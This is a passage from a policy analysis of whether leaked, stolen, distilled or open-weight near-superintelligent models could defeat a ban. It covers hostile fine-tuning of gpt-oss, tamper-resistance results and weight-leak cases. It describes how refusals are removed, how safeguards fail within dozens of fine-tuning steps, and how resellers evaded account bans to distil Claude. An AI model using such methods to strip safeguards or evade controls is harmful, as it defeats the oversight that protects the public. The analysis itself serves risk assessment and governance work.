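The 14 dollars doesn't cover the cost of making the base model or Gemini, the teacher. None of DeepSeek's six distilled models matched R1 on any of the mathematics, science and programming tests that DeepSeek reported for both. The s1 model came close to its teacher on AIME but did not overtake it either. Under a ban, distillation could therefore help a holder catch up with the best permitted model, but probably not pass it, as the step to superintelligence would require. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly describes distillation as economical and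 effective, but says that going beyond human intelligence may take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Whether training adds abilities or draws them out

Such large gains from so little training may mean that the base model acquired the ability in pre-training and only had to learn when to use it. If so, further training has a ceiling, and it could never make a copy superintelligent unless the copy's weights already contained most of what superintelligence requires. If reinforcement learning can teach new abilities, there may be no such ceiling.

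*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the result with 1,000 examples to mean that reasoning is latent in pre-trained weights. *DeepSeek-R1* likewise says that pre-trained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning. V3-Base's pre-training data certainly included plenty of reasoning, since it contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

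DeepSeek therefore repeated its reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI introduced the first of the new reasoning models, so the base model could not have learned from their reasoning. After training, it still scored 18.1% on AIME 2025, against 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. A model can thus learn to reason at length without imitating an earlier reasoning model. The experiment doesn't prove that the ability was new, though, because a model specialised in mathematics was presumably trained on many solutions written by people.

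The results depended heavily on the starting model. In DeepSeek's early experiments, the same kind of training did not meaningfully improve the AIME results of two models, one with 7 billion weights and the other with 16 billion. It began to work well when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion weights and more. This makes it less likely that a near-threshold model would be hard to improve, because a better starting model more often produces correct answers that training can reinforce. After learning to solve easier problems, a model may also become able to solve problems it could not solve at first.

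Some of the apparent gain may be efficiency. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained three small open models with reinforcement learning, cutting off their answers at lengths the models often exceeded before this training. Its subtitle describes the result as trading "test-time scaling for in-budget accuracy", meaning that the models did better within the limit but benefited less from extra computing power at inference. A holder who trained a model this way would have one that was cheaper to run, but not necessarily one that could solve harder problems.

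It is also hard to tell how quickly gains grow with computing power. R1-Zero soon got 90 to 95% of the easier problems in a standard mathematics collection right, and after that more training could barely raise the score. On the hardest problems, its accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%. Performance also jumped late in training, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, so part of the improvement depended on letting the model write longer answers. The final 41,000 chip-hours raised the AIME score by only about two points, from R1-Zero's 77.9% to R1's 79.8%, but DeepSeek used them mainly to make the model more readable and helpful. None of these results covers problems that people haven't already solved.

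*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* uses the term "capability overhang" for abilities that standard tests miss at release. It gives the s1 experiment as an example and describes the problem as poorly understood for open-weight models.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing a model, a developer can look for hidden abilities by modifying it as a hostile user might later. OpenAI tried this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it was about to publish. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversary who could not build such a model from scratch but had expert staff, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. A well-funded holder of a near-superintelligent model would be in a similar position.

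The researchers first removed the model's refusals. It then almost never turned down a dangerous request, and its general ability stayed about the same. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in computer security, where it practiced on hacking exercises. They used OpenAI's most effective training methods, which most outsiders would not have.

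The modified model improved considerably on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer and partly because it had become more capable. On OpenAI's four internal tests, it beat the company's closed model o3 on one, by one point, and scored lower on the other three. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and worse than o3 at computer security. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the level it calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating known threats.

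The comparison with other open models was closer. The modified gpt-oss generally did best, and on SecureBio's tests it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. But on most of the biology tests, at least one other open model did about as well as gpt-oss had before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might add a little to the biological capabilities already available without substantially advancing the frontier, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

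"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compared gpt-oss after hostile training with other open models that had not been through it. The paper acknowledges that this underestimated what those other models could do at worst. Giving them the same training would have made gpt-oss look less exceptional and the case for release somewhat stronger.

Another weakness is that OpenAI gave extra weight to the harm a release would add to what existing models already made possible, a baseline that Özcan and colleagues call a moving target. They also point out that OpenAI relied on its own framework without external oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks but presented no comparable tests. If each new open model scores 3 points above the last, ten releases add 30 points, even though each could pass as a marginal change. Open models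 could therefore reach the threshold of a ban without any developer making a decision that looked reckless. Only a limit that does not rise with each release would prevent this.

OpenAI's test was still more than most developers do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

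The gpt-oss result also suggests that further training improves a model less when the developer has already done a lot of it. Even at one million dollars, the hypothetical adversary's budget would have paid for R1's added stage more than three times over. But DeepSeek began with a model that had no post-training, while gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected improvements in particular fields but no dramatic change in general ability. Leading developers would probably train a near-threshold model just as heavily before it was released or stolen, so anyone holding a copy would find most of the cheap gains already made.

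However, Wallace and colleagues did not test self-improvement, the ability that matters most here. OpenAI's safety framework also tracks this ability, which is how well a model can contribute to AI research. They left it out because they considered gpt-oss far from the framework's High level and thought a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. This judgement was reasonable for gpt-oss, but it would not be safe to apply it to a model already close to automating research.

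### Why the last step could be cheaper or dearer

All these experiments start with models far below superintelligence, and most end at a level that another model had already reached. DeepSeek's R1, for example, scored 79.8% on AIME, almost the same as the 79.2% scored by OpenAI's o1, a closed model released earlier. Unlike DeepSeek, someone trying to build the first superintelligence would have no leading model to follow.

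R1's 5.3% is therefore an unreliable estimate of the remaining step. The share could be smaller, because stronger bases have responded better to reinforcement learning and because the model might already have almost all the abilities it needs. It could also be many times larger, because the developer may already have made the easy improvements and many of the tasks the model still can't do may be ones that no program can grade.

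R1 shows that a large jump in ability does not always require a new pre-training run. A regulator who inspected V3-Base in 2024 and found that it solved about one in six AIME problems would have had little reason to expect that further training, at a twentieth of the cost of pre-training, could raise that to almost four in five. We cannot tell from today's models whether a surprise of that size is still possible near the threshold.

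### Training a model to resist retraining

If a developer could release weights that nobody could improve, the remaining step would be much less worrying. Researchers have worked on a more modest goal called tamper resistance, which means that a released model stays unable or unwilling to help with a particular harmful task even after someone retrains it.

Developers can adjust a model after pre-training by training it to refuse certain requests or by using unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge from it. Some of these methods simulate an attack during training and reward the model for withstanding it.

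*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds the results disappointing. Hostile fine-tuning has consistently undone leading defences within dozens of steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights on a small batch of examples. People who propose new defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack the same defences, the best last several hundred steps. These figures are not directly comparable because a step usually covers several examples. A defence that works against the attacks its inventors anticipated can still fail against a slightly different one, and a real attacker can try many. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

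Even a tenfold improvement would not change much in practice. According to the same paper, thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although it is unclear how hard it would be to find suitable training data. With enough data and training, an attacker can undo any model's safeguards, so a defender can at best make the work burdensome. This might deter casual misusers, but it would hardly hinder a group that could afford the remaining step to superintelligence.

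### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pre-training

The more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports an attempt to do this by removing documents about biological threats from the pre-training data. Checking the documents took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, such filtering can produce models that withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, compared with several hundred for the best adjustments made after pre-training.

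The likely reason is that unlearning often hides knowledge instead of deleting it, so a little retraining brings it back. If a model was never trained on the subject, the attacker has to teach it that knowledge from the beginning.

The filter also removed many harmless documents. Although the filtered model lacked knowledge of biological threats, it could answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper that contained the answer. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can connect it to a search engine, and the developer cannot prevent this. Nobody seems to have tested whether a filtered model with access to such sources does as well on complicated real tasks as a model trained on the subject, but human novices generally search less well than experts.

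OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company had filtered its pre-training data for hazardous biology and used only about half as much material from several biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. After the same training to remove refusals, the two did about equally well in biology. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing a subject, since a model may still learn the subject from what remains. But the result shows that a developer can filter in good faith and gain little protection.

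*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that filtering works best on whole areas of science or engineering, and less well on very specialised topics and on tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. The paper leaves open whether filtering can help when a harmful ability overlaps closely with a useful one, as in computer security, where finding a weakness to attack takes much the same skills as finding one to repair.

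### Why general ability cannot be filtered out

These methods are well suited to knowledge about biological weapons because the dangerous part is narrow. A model can be excellent at programming, law and most of medicine without it, and few legitimate customers will notice the loss.

To move towards superintelligence by improving itself or designing a successor, a near-threshold model would need different abilities: writing software, doing mathematics, planning experiments and learning from the results. Customers pay for the same abilities. A developer could leave papers on machine learning out of the training data, but anyone with a copy of the model could give it the papers afterwards, as with the biology textbook. If the developer also left out programming and mathematics, the model might be safe to release, but only because it would be too weak to be near the threshold.

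Tests of tamper resistance measure how hard it is to restore something the developer removed, not how hard it is to make the model more capable. A holder who wants superintelligence would train the model on difficult problems, much as its developer did. A defence against this would have to block all useful training, which would deprive honest users of one of the main benefits of open weights. Even if the model could not be trained further, the holder could train an unprotected model on its answers, or set many copies of it to work on designing a new model.

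Filtering could also make it unclear whether a ban covers a model. Suppose a model outperformed people at everything except virology, which its developer had filtered out. A ban on AI that is better than humans at all cognitive tasks would allow the model to be published, even though its holder could fill the gap later at modest cost. The Statement on Superintelligence refers to "essentially all" cognitive tasks, which would probably cover such a model, but a court would have to decide how many gaps a model could have and still fit that description.

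## What observation shows about how close released models are and who can use them

The objection to a ban at the threshold depends on copies of near-threshold models existing when the ban begins. One way to judge whether they will is by how far today's downloadable models trail the best closed ones. Recent estimates of this lag mostly range from three to eight months, depending on the tests and on how strictly researchers define catching up.

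### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

For each day of the period up to 28 May, Edwards and Emberson took the open model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag for that day was the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, they resampled the test results many times and recalculated both models' scores each time. If the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, they counted it as having plausibly caught up.

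This test is generous to open models, since one that loses 19 comparisons out of 20 still passes. If Edwards and Emberson had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). On scores alone, it was at least five months behind. But its uncertainty range is 148 to 159, so it may have been as good as some closed models that came out later.

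Estimates from other indexes are similar. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. This measures the lag on the day an open model comes out, when it is smallest. Even with this short lag, GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60. The newest estimate, dated 3 December, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

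### The gap on the day a ban begins

Suppose the lag is four months on the day a ban applies. The best open model then matches the closed frontier of four months before. The best score on Epoch's index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so the difference is

15 × 4/12 = 5 points.

Edwards and Emberson measured the gap in points directly and got 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The two figures probably differ mainly because the test for catching up was generous. The same arithmetic with the stricter lag of six months gives 7.5 points, so 8 points is the better estimate of how far behind a copy would be.

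Five points is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9) and Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3), which Anthropic released about ten weeks apart. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months apart. Anyone with the best open model would therefore be one or a few upgrades behind the laboratory the ban had stopped.

A point on the index has no fixed meaning, so it is hard to say more than that. In 2025 Epoch AI compared a gap of about 7 points to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in its 2026 table those two models are less than 3 points apart. No one knows what score a superintelligence would get, either. The last 8 points before the threshold could be an ordinary upgrade, or they could include the one ability that everything else depends on.

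If the ban halts the leaders just below the threshold and lets everyone else continue up to the same level, open developers will still eventually publish models as good as the ones the leaders stopped at. Without an advancing leader to imitate, they may take longer than four months. ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely suggests a delay closer to a year. A regulator who found no near-threshold copies when the ban began could therefore still face them a year later.

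### Tests of hacking skills

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models at carrying out cyberattacks. AISI gave the two open models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest normally require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

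AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. If the problem was planning, this weakness matters for the remaining step to superintelligence, because AI research also requires long plans.

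Combining both kinds of test, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It says it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they may be slightly better than the tests showed.

AISI says nobody can infer anything about other abilities from these results. Models improve at different speeds in different subjects, and many hacking exercises suit reinforcement learning because their results are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. A model could be four months behind at hacking and much further behind at choosing which experiment to run next.

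Even within computer security, the lag depends on the difficulty of the test. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested how far it could get in exploiting 41 known weaknesses in V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, and suggests that distillation may explain why. A model trained on another model's answers may do well on familiar kinds of problems and fail on the hardest ones. AISI had already warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

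### Why the true distance may be larger

Edwards and Emberson think their four-month estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers have not seen, than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. The index also covers only models that enough people have tested, and leading companies sometimes withhold their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons.

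Experience with DeepSeek's R1 suggests that a good test score can hide a large difference in usefulness. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 in competition mathematics, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used it for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. The paper also says that newer open models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic's models so profitable. So the small lag in 2026 is probably better evidence that open models are close in usefulness than the small lag in early 2025 was.

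Tests may also overstate what all models can do, both open and closed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on tests with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply, because tests favour tasks with a clear right answer. If he is right, both frontier models and the copies are further from superintelligence than their scores suggest, and the gap between them matters less for now.

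Unreleased models are the hardest part of the frontier to observe. Anthropic had at least three in the autumn of 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Training of Model 2 finished in July, so it was about three months old by the end of October. If the best public model is three months behind the best internal one, and the best open model is four months behind the best public one, then the best open model is about seven months behind the best internal one. A laboratory would presumably reach a ban's threshold first with an internal model, so seven months would be the relevant lag for published copies, while a stolen copy of the internal model would have no lag.

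### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) revealed the existence of the unreleased models. METR worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on staff and computing power, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees.

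METR mainly used Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Mowshowitz points out that the estimate had been about 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models, so people who see only public models would underestimate the acceleration.

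The result depends a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different analyses of the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

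METR also looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration within the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data or computing power. It found no significant ones, but it was not confident because its view had changed several times during the work. Outsiders can't easily check any of these conclusions, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

This assessment could mean that the gap between open and closed models is widening, but that depends on whether open developers are also speeding up, and METR did not study open models. If closed frontier models improved at 1.9 times the old rate of 15 points a year and open models kept to the old rate, the gap would grow by 13.5 points in a year, from 8 to more than 21. If open developers sped up equally, the lag would stay the same in months but almost double in points, so a four-month lag would be 9.5 points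 instead of 5.

There is some evidence for each possibility. Raschka's December figure of 93 days does not suggest a widening gap among public models. But the investor Tomasz Tunguz found a gap on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Open and closed models were close together there for nearly a year after R1, and closed models pulled ahead around the start of 2026. Open developers can also use AI for research, but they may not learn quickly how Anthropic does it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company removed evidence partly to avoid giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

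If progress accelerated suddenly just before a ban, the usual lag would be a poor guide. Epoch's four-month figure is an average over five months of fairly steady progress. If a laboratory's models began to do most of its research, the laboratory might make a year's worth of progress at the earlier pace in the last few weeks, and every published copy would be much further behind than the average implies. The larger gap would make the ban more effective at first, but only until the methods behind the jump leaked.

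In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If experts with unusual access can disagree about whether a model has passed such a threshold, a regulator deciding when a ban should begin may not recognise a near-threshold model before its developer publishes it.

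### How released models spread

Copies spread through hosting firms as well as through downloads by individual users. A hosting firm keeps the weights on its own machines and charges customers to use the model. Epoch AI's table of models lists versions of Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 served by Fireworks, and versions of GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking served by Together, although other companies developed all four. Each hosting firm has a complete copy and could keep running it after the developer withdrew the model.

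Price is one reason for the demand. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens in AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese and are spreading in other countries. A ban that only the United States adopted would therefore miss many of the developers and holders.

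Counting the holders is much harder than counting the models. Download counts don't distinguish new holders from old ones downloading the file again. A single download may serve thousands of a hosting firm's customers or sit unused on a student's computer. The thousands of altered versions on Hugging Face show that many people can modify open models, but most people who do so probably work with small ones. The number of holders with enough chips to improve a very large model matters more for a ban.

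Not all developers still publish their best work. Alibaba, for instance, has kept the weights of some of its strongest Qwen models to itself.

### Who could run, retrain or extend a very large model

Almost anyone can use a large open model through a hosting firm, but running one privately requires expensive hardware. The 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost about 2 million dollars at MIRI's price if they were H100s. Universities, medium-sized companies and some rich individuals could afford that.

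Fine-tuning takes more memory, because the usual method stores several numbers for every weight while it adjusts them. This comes to about 16 bytes per weight, so Kimi K3 would need

2.8 trillion weights × 16 bytes = 44.8 trillion bytes, or 44.8 terabytes.

An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the holder would need about 560 of them, worth 17.5 million dollars. Cheaper methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, which takes little more hardware than running the model. These methods can remove refusals or teach a narrow skill, but it is less clear whether they could take a model far beyond its original ability.

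The amount of hardware needed for a substantial extension of a model depends on how much training the model has already had. R1's added training stage took about 5.3% as much chip time as training its base model. This is a real case, but an unreliable guide to the last step before superintelligence. The table applies this share to Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power used to train three newer models. As before, it assumes that H100s train at 40% of their top speed.

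| Model | Training so far (FLOP) | 5.3% of that (FLOP) | H100s to do it in a year | H100s to do it in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 × 10²³ | 41 | 490 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 280 | 3,400 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2,100 | 25,000 |

Epoch AI labels its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. The smallest chip counts are also too low in practice. A very large model would not fit in the memory of so few chips during training, so a holder would have to use more chips for less time.

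Several companies outside the leading American laboratories have already trained models on this scale. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai used 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GLM-4.7, Moonshot 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro, and Alibaba perhaps 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen3-Max. Each run used more computing power than the added stage would take for a model like GPT-5, but less than it would take for a model like Grok 4. If near-threshold models are at least as large as Grok 4, even these companies would need a bigger run than any of these four to add the stage.

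Few others have that many chips. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity, so about 250,000 of every million H100-equivalents are in other countries. If those 250,000 were used for nothing else, they would be enough for about 120 clusters of 2,100 chips, or 15 clusters of 16,000, the number needed to finish a step of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. The number of possible actors therefore falls quickly as the remaining step gets larger. Big companies own many of these chips and use them for other work, so there would be fewer independent actors than clusters, although a group without chips can rent them, including in the United States.

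A holder also needs people who know what to try, or copies of the model that can replace them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update on the company's own research, gives some idea of how well models can do this work. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, but humans were still central to the work. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of these agents a day at list prices, which would come to about $17.5 million a year for a group of 20. Someone who ran a copied model on their own chips would avoid list prices but have fewer chips left for training.

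## What cases of leak, theft and copying show about keeping weights secure

A government could stop laboratories from publishing near-threshold models and still face uncontrolled copies if somebody leaked or stole the weights. Outsiders have leaked weights that companies had shared with them, and thieves have taken designs from Google and OpenAI. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading closed model's weights.

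### LLaMA and Miqu

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, in early March, somebody posted a link to a copy on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could then download it. The leaker probably didn't have to break into anything, since Meta had already sent the files to many people. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating.

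In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model the French company Mistral offered only through its servers. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. Mensch made little effort to get it back, and only suggested in a comment that the poster credit the company.

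*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, refers to both incidents and counts at least one, and arguably both, as the irreversible leak of a model that was then among the best in the world.

Both models apparently leaked through people who had received them legitimately. The two cases show that weights shared with selected outsiders can quickly become public. A developer can prevent this kind of leak by keeping the weights on its own servers, as most developers of leading closed models try to do, but the cases provide little evidence about how well those servers would withstand an attack.

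### Designs stolen from Google and OpenAI

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, according to the charges described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* An indictment from 2025 put the number of files at more than 1,000. The charges concerned designs, not model weights. The files covered Google's AI chips, networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training AI.

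Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding meanwhile founded Zhisuan, a company in China, to develop systems for training large models. In a company document, Zhisuan claimed "experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computational power platform" and proposed to replicate and upgrade it. While Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used Ding's identification card to make it seem that Ding was at the office. According to the original indictment, Google found the uploads only in late December 2023, after learning that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload, and Ding had already downloaded the material to his own computer.

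In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the trade-secret thefts, with restitution of nearly $190,000 (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

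Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities connected with him. But punishment four years after the first upload cannot take back what other people may have learned from the files.

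OpenAI had a smaller breach in early 2023. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024), a hacker got into the company's internal messages and took details about the design of its technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but not the public, reasoning that the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. The public found out 15 months later from the *New York Times*.

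Someone who steals a design still has to pay for training, so the theft does not create an uncontrolled copy. But it could make an existing copy more dangerous. Suppose a group has downloaded a near-threshold model but doesn't know how to improve it. If the leading laboratory has an unpublished training method that would work, the group would only have to steal that method.

Methods are also harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that methods are spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories, and that a brief conversation is enough to pass some of them on. It lists 44 ways to steal them.

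### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it to only about 40 companies because it was so good at finding security flaws. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that a few people in a private chat group began using the model the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Hackers had taken information about Anthropic's past practices from Mercor, a company involved in AI training, and the group used it to guess the model's online location.

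According to The Next Web, the group showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration. Bloomberg first reported the story on 21 April. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a contractor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

Nobody in the group is known to have obtained the weights, although the headline used the word "leaked". They could use the model only while it ran on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, so Anthropic could still shut them out, and they could not have retrained the model or kept it.

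David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if members of a random online forum could get in, China already had. He also thought that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. His remark about China was a guess, and he too was talking about access to the model, not possession of its weights. The incident does show that a company can restrict a model and within hours lose control over who uses it.

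### The distillation campaigns alleged in 2026

Distillation is a third way for outsiders to obtain a closed model's abilities, besides publication and theft. They can train their own model on the closed model's answers. They can also have the closed model grade their model's answers during reinforcement learning, which is useful for tasks that an ordinary program can't grade.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude, or training their own models on its outputs, on an industrial scale. They allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

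| Developer | Alleged exchanges | What the developer wanted to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Programming, tool use, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The developers allegedly went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any account that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. A single request, such as one that asked Claude to act as a data analyst, could look harmless. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

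Some of the requests were for Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which produces the kind of examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to the requests, and information from other companies. For example, details of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But its post does not include the records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution or the counts. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter, and it cites the campaigns in arguing for chip export controls, which it already supported.

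None of the three developers had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Earlier in February, OpenAI had also told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was distilling American models.

Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over where illicit distillation ends and normal practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method when developers use it on their own models. In July, companies including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter supporting open-weight models, and OpenAI signed later. According to the Hindustan Times, the letter defended distillation as a standard technique and asked policymakers to act only against direct misappropriation.

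The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a developer gained. The s1 experiment needed only a thousand well-chosen examples, and DeepSeek used 800,000 to distil R1. The 150,000 exchanges alleged against DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total, could therefore have been useful. A company that looks only for very heavy traffic might miss a careful distiller.

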